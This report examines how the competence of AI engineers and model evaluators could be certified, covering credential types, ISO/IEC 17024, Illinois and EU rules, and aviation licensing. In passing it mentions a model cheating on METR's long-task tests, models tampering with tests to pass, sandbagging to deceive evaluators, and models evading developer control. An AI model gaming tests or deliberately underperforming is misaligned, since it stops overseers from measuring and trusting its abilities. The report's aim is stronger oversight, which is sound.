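# Certifying the competence of AI engineers and model evaluators

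## What does it mean to vouch for someone's competence?

Certifying competence means formally stating, based on some evidence, that a person is fit to do a particular kind of work. In Britain, pilots, nurses and gas engineers need such a statement before they can practise. It can rest on an examination, the word of a supervisor who watched the person work, or a state licence that draws on both. AI engineers train, modify or deploy AI systems. Model evaluators design, run or interpret tests of what an AI model can or will do. Both occupations are young, and it is much less clear who could vouch for the people in them, or how.

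In the summer of 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, tested OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before its release. METR wanted to estimate the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In some attempts the model did things that METR classed as cheating. Counting those attempts as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, which is beyond the range where METR considers its test reliable, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*.

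Reports of this kind can influence OpenAI's decision to release a model, whether or not this one did. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI rates what its models can do in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and matches the safeguards for launch to those ratings. A badly wrong measurement could lead to the wrong safeguards or a premature launch.

A reader of the report has reason to ask whether its author can tell a model that solved a task from one that found a way around it, knew how to set the model up to show everything it could do, and has done this recently with similar models. The reader would also want to know whether the author was free to publish. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. A certificate of competence can't establish this kind of independence, because a very able evaluator may still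 need a client's approval to publish.

### Certificates, licences and signatures

An attestation is any formal statement by a responsible party that a person is competent to do specified work. The common forms differ in who makes the statement and in what happens when that party withdraws it. Accreditation is similar, but it applies to an organisation.

| Form | Who issues it | What it covers | What the holder loses on withdrawal |
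|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | A certification body, usually private | A person, against a published standard | The right to claim the certificate and use its mark |
| Licence | A government agency, or a body that a statute sets up | A person, for an occupation or activity | The legal right to do the work |
| Registration | A government agency or statutory regulator | A person's place on an official list | The place on the list, and any title or right to practise that depends on it |
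| Accreditation | An accreditation body | An organisation that certifies, tests or audits | The outside recognition behind its certificates or reports |
| Sign-off | A named supervisor | One person doing one task to standard, under observation | Permission to do that task alone, usually at that workplace only |

The Institute for Credentialing Excellence's *Basic Guide to Credentialing Terminology* (2020), an American glossary, makes the same main distinction between certification, which is voluntary and non-governmental, and a licence, which is mandatory and based on statute. It has no entry for a supervisor's sign-off, probably because a sign-off is seldom used outside the workplace where it was written.

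People use these words less consistently than the table suggests. The American Nurses Association's *Credentialing Definitions* warns that usage varies across settings and countries. The distinction between voluntary and compulsory can also blur. Some regulators accept a voluntary certificate as proof of fitness for a licence, and an employer who hires only certificate holders makes the certificate compulsory for anyone who wants that job.

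A licence can protect a title, an activity, or both. *UK regulated professions and their regulators*, from the Department for Business and Trade, explains that a profession counts as regulated under Britain's Professional Qualifications Act if the law requires qualifications or experience to carry out certain activities or to use a certain title. The Health and Care Professions Council, for example, lists only protected titles for dietitians, but for hearing aid dispensers it also regulates the function.

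The difference matters to anyone who wants to work without the credential. According to HCPC's *Misuse of title*, a person commits an offence by using a protected title with intent to deceive, or by falsely implying that they hold the qualification. A "food coach" who draws up eating plans and is open about not being a dietitian probably commits no offence. But a different job title would not protect an unregistered person who fits hearing aids.

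If the law protected only the title "model evaluator", anyone could still test models and publish the results under another name. Protecting the practice would stop them, but the law would then have to define where evaluation begins, since students, journalists and rival companies all test models. In May 2025, the Department for Business and Trade's list of regulated professions included farriers and flight examiners but no AI occupation. The absence of a statute does not prove that standards are low. Lester (2025), in *Professional (self-)regulation and qualified status in the UK*, describes a range from "rules for joining the club" to a legal licence to practise, and sees no clear evidence that independent regulators do better than professions that regulate themselves.

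### What engineers and evaluators do

"AI engineer" covers a wide range of jobs. One engineer gathers and filters the data that a model learns from. Another sets up the training run and monitors it for problems. Many work only with finished models, which they adjust with further training or connect to a company's databases and tools, and then monitor once customers are using them. A single certificate for all of this would have to be very long or test each job only superficially.

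Evaluators have a narrower job that requires some unusual skills. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the tester gave it a poor prompt, too little time or the wrong tools. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, so that it fails only when it lacks the ability. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one with its guardrails off. It also gave METR access to the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and a guide to setting up Codex, the software that lets the model work as a coding agent. An evaluator who misused any of these could have understated what the model can do.

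Grading comes next. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but a model can also pass by tampering with the tests, and someone has to catch this. Finally, the evaluator writes a report that gives the result, its uncertainty, the access the company allowed and the choices the result depends on. In METR's case, the choice about cheating mattered more than any other detail.

Experts partly agree on what people in this line of work should know. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts in AI assurance, a wider field that includes auditing as well as model evaluation. The interviewees named technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management as areas of expertise, but disagreed about how much of each a practitioner needs and how to apply it. Evaluation methods are also in dispute. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators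 test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remain about the state of the science. This complicates certification, because an examiner needs to know which answers are right.

### What an assessor can find out

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2026) defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". This definition is sensible, but it combines several things that an assessor has to examine separately.

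Knowledge is what a person can state and explain. An evaluator should know what a 50% time horizon is, and why an estimate becomes unreliable when the test contains few tasks that long. A written exam tests this kind of knowledge well, because examiners can give thousands of candidates the same questions and mark the answers with little dispute. It shows almost nothing about whether a candidate can get a test running when the software keeps crashing.

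To vouch for someone's competence, an assessor has to see them do a known task to a standard. Watching them on the job shows how they handle real work, but only the work that happens to come up that day. A simulator lets the assessor choose the conditions, including those too rare or too dangerous to wait for, but its value depends on how closely it resembles the job. For a model evaluator, the equivalent of a simulator might be a replayed evaluation whose traps the examiner already knows.

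Evaluators need judgement when the procedure doesn't cover a case. They might have a rule to mark cheating as failure, for example, but still have to decide whether a shortcut nobody has seen before is cheating. An oral board, in which a panel of experts questions the candidate, can test this judgement by pressing for reasons and changing the facts halfway through. But the board hears only what candidates say they would do, which favours fluent speakers. Surprising candidates in a simulator is a better test. Observing their work for months may be the best, provided that something unusual happens in that time.

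None of these methods, used once, can show that someone has done the work recently, a requirement called currency. A certificate from 2023 may accurately describe the holder's competence that year, but it doesn't show that they have done the work since. Currency requires a dated record of recent work. Because that record shows only that the person did the work, many occupations add a repeat test.

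### Measuring the right thing, and agreeing on it

An assessment can measure the wrong thing even when everyone follows the rules. The 2025 draft of ISO's standard for certifying people defines validity as evidence that an assessment measures what its scheme intends it to measure (ISO, 2025). A typing test for model evaluators would give consistent scores but have hardly any validity. A multiple-choice test on AI terminology has the same fault if employers read a pass as proof that someone can run an evaluation.

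The other way is for the result to depend on who happened to be watching. Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different assessors give the same person the same rating, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Raw agreement can flatter it. Suppose two assessors each judge the same 200 candidates, and each of them fails 20. They agree on 170 people, or 85%, which sounds good. But two assessors who each failed 20 people at random would agree about 82% of the time, simply because nearly everybody passes. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, takes that luck out:

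κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

On this scale, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The assessors each failed 20 people but agreed on only 5 of them. The example is invented, but the same arithmetic applies wherever supervisors sign off almost everyone.

High agreement between assessors doesn't guarantee that their judgments are valid, since they can share a mistake. In model evaluation, for example, one school of evaluators might count a model's cheating as failure while another counts it as success. Assessors trained within each school could agree closely with one another, but a candidate's result would depend on which school examined them.

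In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) describe two ways certification can fail. In symbol-substance decoupling, the certificate holder does not meet the criteria. In means-ends decoupling, the holder meets the criteria, but they do not achieve the programme's purpose. To address the first problem, they recommend repeated assessment by independent assessors who gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's paperwork. Correcting ineffective criteria requires someone to re-examine the job itself.

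### ISO/IEC 17024

ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for organisations that certify people. Its third edition, from March 2026, replaces the 2012 edition. It sets requirements for certification bodies, and accreditation bodies use it to decide which of them to recognise. One accreditation body, IAS (2026), is applying a 36-month transition to the new edition. Because the standard applies to organisations, a person holds a certificate from a certification body rather than ISO/IEC 17024 itself. If that body is accredited, an outside organisation has checked it against the standard.

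The 2025 draft describes in detail how certification should work, and the published edition keeps its chapter structure. Every certificate needs a scheme that defines its scope, the job and its tasks, and the competence each task requires. The scheme must be based on a task analysis, which ISO calls a job or practice analysis, and the certification body must keep that analysis up to date. Most of a certificate's validity comes from this step. The standard does not specify the tasks of any occupation, so an accredited certificate for AI engineers would be only as good as the analysis of their work behind it.

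Much of the rest of the standard separates people who might do each other favours. Whoever decides on a certificate must have taken no part in training or examining the candidate. Trainers may not examine their own trainees unless the certification body can show how it controls the conflict of interest. ISO lists familiarity as a threat to impartiality, along with money and intimidation. An ordinary supervisor's sign-off therefore looks doubtful, since the supervisor has often trained the person and works beside them every day. But the supervisor has also seen far more of the person's work than any examiner will, so separating the roles gives up some of that knowledge for the sake of independence.

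The body must also monitor whether examiners' judgements are reliable and fair, for example by sitting in on examinations or reviewing their reports, and must act on any deficiencies it finds. It has to check candidates' identities, keep unauthorised aids out of the room and check the results for signs of cheating. If it uses AI at any stage, it must have subject experts validate the results, maintain human oversight and disclose the use.

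Certificates carry an expiry date, and holders must agree to stop claiming certified status if the certification body withdraws it. ISO sets no interval for recertification, so each scheme must justify its own, taking into account, where relevant, changes in technology, the maturity of the field and the harm an incompetent person could do. A certification body could defend an interval of six months or five years if its reasons satisfied its accreditor. Holders cannot be recertified solely on their own declaration that they are still competent.

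## What must AI engineers and evaluators prove today?

The law requires AI engineers and evaluators to prove very little. Lawmakers in Illinois and Brussels have begun to add competence requirements to their AI rules, but none of the provisions below requires a person to hold a certificate or pass an examination. Most require a company to find competent people but let the company decide who qualifies, and often those people will judge that company's own models.

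| Rule | Who must be competent | Applies from | Who chooses or approves them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | The outside auditor of a large AI developer | January 2028 | The developer |
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.4 | The team that evaluates a model | Now, for companies that signed the Code | The developer |
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Independent external evaluators | Now, for companies that signed the Code | The developer |
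| EU AI Act, Article 26 | People who oversee a high-risk AI system in use | December 2027 or August 2028 | The organisation using the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 31 | Organisations that assess high-risk AI systems | Now | A national authority |

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed on 6 July 2026, places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This is the risk that a single incident involving the model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident might be a biological attack planned with the model's help, or the model evading its developer's control.

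Each company must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. According to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the Act mostly follows the California and New York regimes but departs from them by requiring this audit. California and New York require a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but not to commission an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

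The auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit". The Act's one concrete example is having employed or hired people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Read literally, this tests the firm, which could pass by having employed such experts in the past. The wording doesn't expressly require any of them to work on the audit in question. A court might well require more, since the firm must be competent to perform that particular audit. But the Act doesn't define "demonstrated competence" or "technical expertise", or specify to whom the firm must demonstrate its competence.

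The Act is equally unclear about the method auditors must use. It requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are an established set of rules for auditing financial statements. The Act doesn't specify whether those rules apply to AI audits or, if not, what auditors should use instead.

The finished report must list the personnel involved and carry the lead auditor's signature "certifying the results of the audit". By signing, the lead auditor vouches for the findings, not for a person's competence as a supervisor's sign-off does. The lead auditor needs no stated qualification to sign, and the list of personnel doesn't have to include their qualifications. The list could still be useful, because readers can look up what those people have done before.

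The technical skill needed for the audit will depend on the framework that the developer writes for itself. If a company promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, an auditor with a compliance background can confirm that the test took place and that a senior manager reviewed the result. But if the company promises to use the best available elicitation, the auditor has to know what good elicitation looks like. A vague framework is therefore easier to audit, which gives developers an unwelcome incentive to write one. The Act limits this a little by requiring a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, whatever the framework contains.

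Outside evaluators who test the models, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, have even less to prove. When a large developer releases a model, it must summarise the extent of their involvement, but the Act sets no standard of competence for them. It also sets none for the company's own risk assessors, although it protects them from retaliation if they report a danger.

The legislature was far more exact about independence than about competence. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must disclose conflicts of interest, including those of individual staff. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, though the developer may insist on review at its own premises and restrict note-taking.

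Illinois has no register of approved auditors and no procedure for approving them. Developers, by contrast, must file disclosure statements with the state's emergency management agency from 2027, and the agency will publish a list of those that have filed. Penalties also fall only on developers. The Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to have the audit performed as the Act requires, for up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Attorney General could perhaps argue that an audit by an incompetent firm doesn't count, but a court would then be judging the auditor's competence after the audit was over, in a case against the developer.

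Illinois has ordered an audit of AI developers but has no agreed way to tell who can both audit a company and evaluate a frontier model. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) writes that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". That is a little too strong, because plenty of people audit companies and a smaller number evaluate frontier models. The British government's plan for an AI assurance profession suggests that the gap isn't only an American one. The state agency may recommend changes to the Act in its yearly reports, but the first is due in January 2029, a year after the audit duty begins.

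Developers may need auditors much sooner than that. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Federal rules could also eventually displace the Illinois standard. The Act lets a developer comply by meeting a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the state agency has designated it and its audit requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. Because "demonstrated competence" is undefined, the agency would have little to compare a federal auditor's qualifications against.

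### Who counts as qualified in Europe

European rules come closer to describing an evaluator. Companies can voluntarily sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models and assumes that only about 5 to 15 companies will fall under it.

Appendix 3.4 of the Code deals with the teams that run evaluations. A team must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question, so a test for help with biological weapons needs people who understand biology as well as people who understand models. The Code then gives three "indicative" qualifications, joined by "or":

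- a PhD relevant to the risk, recognised and peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent experience in research or engineering;
- having designed or developed an evaluation method for that risk which is published, and which is either peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years of work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is nascent, equivalent experience from studying it or from working in a field with directly transferable knowledge.

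These criteria are mostly proxies for competence. A virologist with a doctorate meets the PhD criterion without ever having run a model evaluation, and the team then depends on someone else for that skill. Having designed a published method is better evidence, but designing a test is different work from running someone else's test on a new model. The allowance for nascent fields is sensible, since few people could have spent three years testing for a risk that models have only just begun to pose, but it also allows the criterion to be interpreted very loosely.

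None of the qualifications has a time limit. A PhD from 2012 counts as much as one from last year, and nobody has to show recent work with a current model. The Code also does not call for an assessor to watch any team member work.

The Code sets stricter requirements for evaluations than for the people who run them. Under Appendix 3.2, evaluators must use state-of-the-art elicitation and reduce the risk that a model deceives them by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Their elicitation must at least match what the relevant criminals or other misusers could manage. It must also match how customers will use the model, for example with the same tools and surrounding software. An assessor could turn much of this into a practical test by giving the candidate a model, a budget and a threat, and checking whether the candidate gets as much out of the model as a capable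 attacker would. The Code doesn't require such a test and relies on CVs to establish evaluators' competence.

Good evaluators can produce bad results in bad conditions, so the Code also requires a team to have enough computing power, engineering support and access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. The team must have enough time too, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

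The qualifications apply to the full risk assessment that a company carries out before it puts a model on the market, and to later repeats of that assessment. Companies also run lighter, often automated evaluations during development, which don't have to follow Appendix 3. So the people who track a model's abilities from month to month may need none of the listed qualifications, even though their results can trigger a deeper assessment.

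### When nobody qualified can be found

Appendix 3.5 adds independent external evaluators to the company's own team. To be "adequately qualified", they must:

- have significant expertise in the field of the risk, and be technically skilled and experienced in conducting model evaluations;
- have suitable protocols for information security, both internal and external;
- have agreed to protect commercially confidential information, if they need access to it.

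Here the Code requires experience in model evaluation, so it is stricter than the list for in-house teams. It doesn't specify how much experience, or of what quality. The other two conditions concern whether the company can trust the evaluator with secrets. That is a reasonable worry when the evaluator may handle an unreleased model with its guardrails off, but it is unrelated to whether the evaluator's measurements are right.

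A company may skip the external evaluation in two situations. The first is when the new model is similar to, or safer than, a model that already counts as a safe reference. The new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin, and there must be no known differences between the two that would materially raise the risk.

The other is that the company can't find a qualified evaluator. It has to start looking early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and must promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still can't appoint someone with adequate qualifications, it may go ahead, but it must count the missing evaluation as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

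A company's own tests may put a model just below its danger threshold for biology. Without an outside check, the company should treat that result as less certain and allow a wider margin, which might put the model over the threshold. But the Code gives no figure for the margin, and the company applies it to its own product. The company also makes the initial judgement of which evaluators are adequately qualified. It could set the standard so high that it finds nobody and proceeds alone, or low enough to appoint an agreeable firm with little experience.

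The Commission's AI Office is the main check on this, because signatories must report their measures and processes to it. It would need staff who can recognise a weak evaluator. In a statement published with the final Code, the chairs and vice-chairs who led its drafting urged the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people, and described the market for top technical talent interested in government work as "extremely tight". The office has to recruit from the same small group of people as the companies, the outside evaluators and Britain's AI Security Institute.

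### Competence duties in the AI Act

The AI Act, which is binding, deals with competence mainly in its rules for "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, an organisation that uses such a system must assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. These overseers supervise the system once it is in use, and are neither engineers nor evaluators in the usual sense. The article sets no test or minimum training for them, requires no record of how the organisation judged them, and leaves the organisation free to arrange its own resources. The requirement for authority is still useful, because an overseer who spots an error needs to be able to act on it.

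This duty doesn't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that delayed Article 26 but didn't otherwise change it. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered through product-safety law. Lawmakers said the delay was needed because technical standards and the appointment of national authorities were late.

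The Act is stricter with "notified bodies", the outside organisations that check some high-risk systems before they go on the market. A national authority must assess and designate each one, so a public body checks competence before the work starts, which is unusual. Under the European Commission's *Article 31*, a notified body must have "the requisite competence in the specific field". It must permanently have enough staff with experience and knowledge of the relevant types of AI system, and enough expertise of its own to judge any work it contracts out. It also needs liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability. This gives it a financial reason to be careful, which auditors don't have under the Illinois Act.

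A notified body and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, apart from systems the body needs for its own operations. They also may not do consultancy work that could compromise their independence. These rules protect their judgement but somewhat limit their knowledge, because the people who best understand how such systems fail are often those who build them, and the knowledge of an assessor who left an AI company two years ago may already be somewhat out of date.

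The Omnibus makes the approval more specific by introducing a list of codes for the kinds of system that a body is competent to assess. Some codes refer to the product that contains the AI, some to biometric uses, and some to the underlying technology. A body that can assess one kind of AI-enabled product therefore isn't automatically approved to assess facial recognition. The Commission can add or remove codes as the technology changes. This is a sensible way to certify competence in a field as broad as AI, and it would suit individuals too, but the codes apply only to organisations.

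Bodies that already check products under other EU safety laws have a simpler route. They may assess the AI in those products if an authority has checked that they meet the AI Act's main independence and competence requirements. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The European Commission also plans guidelines on the competences of conformity assessment bodies, which may eventually help define "requisite competence". None of this covers the evaluation of frontier models as such, since notified bodies assess high-risk systems.

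If the Act places any competence duty on AI engineers, it is the general duty on AI literacy, which the Omnibus weakened. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the old and new wording. Companies that provide or use AI systems previously had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They now have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

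Under the new wording, a company that offers a decent course has a good defence even if some of its staff learn nothing from it, whereas under the old wording a regulator could ask whether the staff knew enough. The duty also concerns people who deal with the "operation and use" of AI systems, which is an awkward description of someone who trains a model. The Act places heavy demands on some AI systems, but engineers don't have to prove anything personally before building them.

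### Government evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from US Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would change who chooses the evaluators. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, Hashim and colleagues report. Like two rival bills, it would also set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create an evaluations regime for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

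A government evaluator wouldn't depend on the developer for the next contract, which would avoid the most obvious weakness of the Illinois and European arrangements. An evaluator stationed in a company would also see far more of its work than an auditor who visits once a year. But someone who works beside the company's engineers every day may come to share their assumptions, which is the familiarity that ISO warns about. The government would also have to decide who is qualified, a question that Illinois left open, and find enough people who met its standard.

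One of the rival bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would license models rather than engineers or evaluators, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audit could continue alongside a federal regime.

### Voluntary certificates

People who want a credential anyway can choose from a growing number of voluntary ones. Two of the better known come from established professional associations. IAPP, which began as an association for privacy professionals, offers the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certificate (AIGP). ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, offers Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). Both are based on a multiple-choice exam, so no assessor watches the candidate work. Anyone can take the AIGP exam, but only people who already hold a recognised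 audit credential can take the AAIA exam. Holders keep either certificate largely by attending further courses, which doesn't prove that they can still do the job.

Lead auditor certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 concern a standard for how an organisation manages its AI, through policies, assigned responsibilities and records. Several training companies issue these certificates on their own terms, typically after a course and an exam, and some reserve the full title for people who can document audit experience. Documented experience is better evidence than an exam alone, though it mainly shows that the person took part in audits. These audits also examine the organisation's management, and a company with excellent policies and records could still test a dangerous model poorly.

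Other schemes deal more directly with assessing particular AI systems. The IEEE, an engineering association, runs CertifAIEd, which trains assessors to judge systems on ethical criteria such as transparency and bias. ForHumanity, a non-profit, writes audit criteria for AI systems and trains people to audit against them. BABL AI, an auditing company, teaches algorithm auditing. An employer who relies on one of these schemes should check the issuer's current handbook to see whether an assessor watches candidates carry out an audit and what holders must do to renew.

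All these schemes grew out of governance, auditing or ethics, and none focuses mainly on evaluating frontier models. In Illinois, an auditing firm could reasonably offer an AAIA as evidence that its staff know how to audit, but it would do little to show the "technical expertise in the safety of frontier models" that the Act also mentions. To show that expertise, the firm would probably have to point to evaluations its staff had already done, and the developer would have to judge whether they had done them well.

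## How does aviation decide that a pilot or mechanic is competent?

To become an airline captain in the United States, a pilot needs signatures from instructors, examiners and check pilots who have watched the pilot fly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues pilot "certificates", which are licences in the ordinary sense because flying without one is illegal. Congress has set a minimum number of flying hours for airline pilots, but the industry still argues about how much those hours show about a pilot's competence.

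### From first lesson to captain

Suppose a student is learning to fly in a Cessna 172, a small single-engine aeroplane. Her instructor is the first person to vouch for her, by deciding when she can fly alone. *Solo requirements for student pilots*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), lists what must happen first. The instructor tests her on the flying rules, the airspace around her airport and the aircraft's limits, then goes through every wrong answer with her. She trains in 15 groups of manoeuvres and procedures, including stalls, crosswind landings and approaches with a simulated engine failure. When the instructor judges her proficient, he writes an endorsement in her logbook.

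The endorsement covers one make and model of aircraft and lasts 90 days. To fly alone at night, she needs a separate endorsement, after night training at the airport she will use. She must meet further requirements before flying solo more than 25 nautical miles from her starting airport, under eCFR's *Solo cross-country flight requirements*. Some aircraft have their own rules. For example, someone without a helicopter rating needs at least 20 hours of training in the Robinson R-22, a light helicopter, before flying it alone, according to eCFR.

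This sign-off combines the roles of trainer and assessor, which ISO's standard is meant to keep apart. The regulation requires the combination, since an instructor may authorise a solo flight only for a student they have trained in the same or a similar model of aircraft. The risk is at least limited, because the student flies without passengers.

More people depend on the next decision, which is whether to grant the student a private pilot certificate. Before she can take the practical test, her instructor must sign an endorsement stating that he has trained her within the previous two calendar months and that she is ready. An examiner then checks his judgment by questioning her on the ground and flying with her. The examiner is usually a private individual whom the FAA has designated and the applicant pays. If she fails, she needs more training and a new endorsement before she can try again.

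Her result also counts toward her instructor's pass rate. One way for instructors to keep their privileges is to have endorsed at least five applicants in the past 24 months, with at least 80% passing on the first attempt. The pass rate is a crude measure, since an instructor can raise it by not endorsing applicants who might fail. But it gives the FAA some evidence of whether an instructor's endorsements are reliable, and most employers don't have similar evidence about their own supervisors' sign-offs.

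The student repeats the sequence of training, endorsement and test for an instrument rating, which lets her fly in cloud, and again for a commercial certificate. To work for an airline she then needs an airline transport pilot (ATP) certificate. The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) sets the normal minimums at age 23 and 1,500 flying hours. Before she can take the written test, she must complete a course with 30 hours in the classroom and 10 in simulators. She must also pass another practical test.

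An airline transport pilot (ATP) certificate shows that a pilot can fly to an airline standard, but it doesn't cover any particular airliner. For that she needs a type rating, which she earns by passing a test on that type of aircraft, normally in a simulator. The system works as long as aircraft under one type rating behave alike, an assumption that failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX.

Under the FAA's *Pilot Professional Development* (2020), she must still watch some flights from the observer's seat in the cockpit before her airline can let her fly passengers. She then flies as first officer, the second-in-command, beside a check pilot, an experienced pilot at the airline whom the FAA has approved to supervise and test others. This stage, called operating experience, normally lasts at least 25 hours. The check pilot "essentially 'signs off' on all the training", as Smith, Bjerke and colleagues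 put it in *Pilot Source Study 2015* (2016).

Under a 1995 FAA rule, those 25 hours must include at least four real flights from take-off to landing ("operating cycles"), and the new pilot must fly at least two of them herself. The rule also requires her to fly 100 hours on the line within 120 days of her test, so that she doesn't lose the skills she has just proved she has. An airline can extend the 120 days to 150 after a check pilot has observed her, according to a check pilot's letter to the FAA (2018).

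To become a captain, she needs 1,000 hours of airline flying or certain closely related experience, further training, and another period of operating experience under a check pilot. This time an FAA inspector must also watch her fly at least one leg. This is a useful precaution because the check pilot's employer has spent a lot of money training her and may be short of captains.

### How an examiner tests judgement

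A steep turn is easy to mark because the limits are numerical. For a private pilot, the FAA's Airman Certification Standards call for a bank of about 45 degrees, with altitude held within 100 feet and airspeed within 10 knots. Judgement is harder to mark, because a pilot can make a foolish decision and still land safely.

The standards, which began to replace older ones in 2016, divide each task into three lists: what the applicant must know, what she must be able to do, and which risks she must "identify, assess, and mitigate". For the steep turn, the risks include colliding with another aircraft and becoming so absorbed in the instruments that she loses track of where she is. For weather, they include deciding whether to go and when to turn back. For each task he selects, the examiner must test every listed skill unless the standards provide otherwise, but he needs to test only one of the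 risks.

He usually does so with a scenario. He might ask the applicant to plan a trip to a family wedding with the cloud getting lower along the route, and ask what would make her cancel. Once they are in the air, he can tell her the destination has closed. He watches and listens for whether she checks the fuel before choosing another airport, keeps looking outside while she reads the chart, and decides before her options run out.

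This is better than asking an examiner whether somebody "has good judgement", because examiners know what they should all be looking for and the applicant knows what to practise. But she also knows that she is taking a test, and she can learn the expected answers. It is much easier to tell an examiner that she would cancel the wedding trip than to cancel it with her family waiting in the back seats. The standards also leave the examiner to decide how good her plan for dealing with a risk has to be, and examiners don't always agree.

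### How a pilot's qualification lapses

An American pilot certificate has no expiry date, but different parts of the right to use it lapse at different times.

| Pilot | What the pilot needs | How often | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student flying alone | A new endorsement for that make and model | Every 90 days | Instructor |
| Pilot in command, with a few exceptions | A flight review | Every 24 calendar months | Instructor |
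| Private pilot carrying passengers | Three take-offs and landings | Within the past 90 days | The pilot's own logbook |
| Airline pilot | Three take-offs and landings in that type | Within the past 90 days | The airline's records |
| Airline first officer | A proficiency check or approved simulator training | Every 12 months | Check pilot or simulator instructor |
| Airline captain | A proficiency check | Every 12 months, with a second check or simulator training at six months | Check pilot |
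| Airline captain | A line check | Every 12 months | Check pilot |

The rule on take-offs and landings requires only recent practice, so three poor landings count as much as three good ones. The reviews and checks are meant to catch the poor ones. A private pilot who flies every weekend may have bad habits that nobody notices until the flight review, which can be as short as an hour on the ground and an hour in the air.

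The two airline checks, both of which airlines have to pay for, also test different things. In a proficiency check, normally in a simulator, the check pilot can simulate an engine failure just after take-off and see how the pilot responds. In a line check, the check pilot rides along on an ordinary flight and sees how the captain briefs the crew and handles delays, but will probably never see an emergency.

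According to eCFR, an airline pilot who misses her three required landings has to make them up under a check pilot's supervision. If she misses her recurrent training or a proficiency check, she becomes unqualified and needs what the regulations call requalification training. A pilot who flies a manoeuvre badly during a proficiency check can get extra training on the spot and try again. If she still can't do it, the airline cannot use her until she passes. This arrangement is humane and probably saves a lot of money, but it makes teaching harder to separate from testing.

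Some of the intervals don't follow an obvious logic. A student's solo endorsement expires after 90 days, but the FAA confirmed in a legal interpretation that a qualified pilot learning to fly another category of aircraft, such as a helicopter, can fly it alone on an endorsement with no time limit. Presumably the FAA trusts qualified pilots to know when they are out of practice, though any pilot can misjudge this.

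### Mechanics sign for the work

Aircraft mechanics also need an FAA certificate, with a rating for airframes, engines or both. They qualify through practical experience (18 months for one rating, 30 for both) or a course at an approved school, and then take written, oral and practical tests. Once certified, they vouch for repairs with their own signature.

Under Part 43 of the federal aviation regulations, a mechanic who finishes a job records what was done and when, then adds a signature, a certificate number and the kind of certificate. The signature approves the aircraft for return to service only with respect to that work, so a mechanic who replaces a brake isn't vouching for the engine. If the brake fails the following week, investigators can use the record to identify who replaced it.

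An apprentice with no certificate can do the same repair if a certificated mechanic watches closely enough to make sure the work is right and stays on hand to answer questions. The mechanic then signs for the repair. Because the mechanic has taken responsibility for the result, nobody has to state that the apprentice is competent, even if the apprentice works this way for years.

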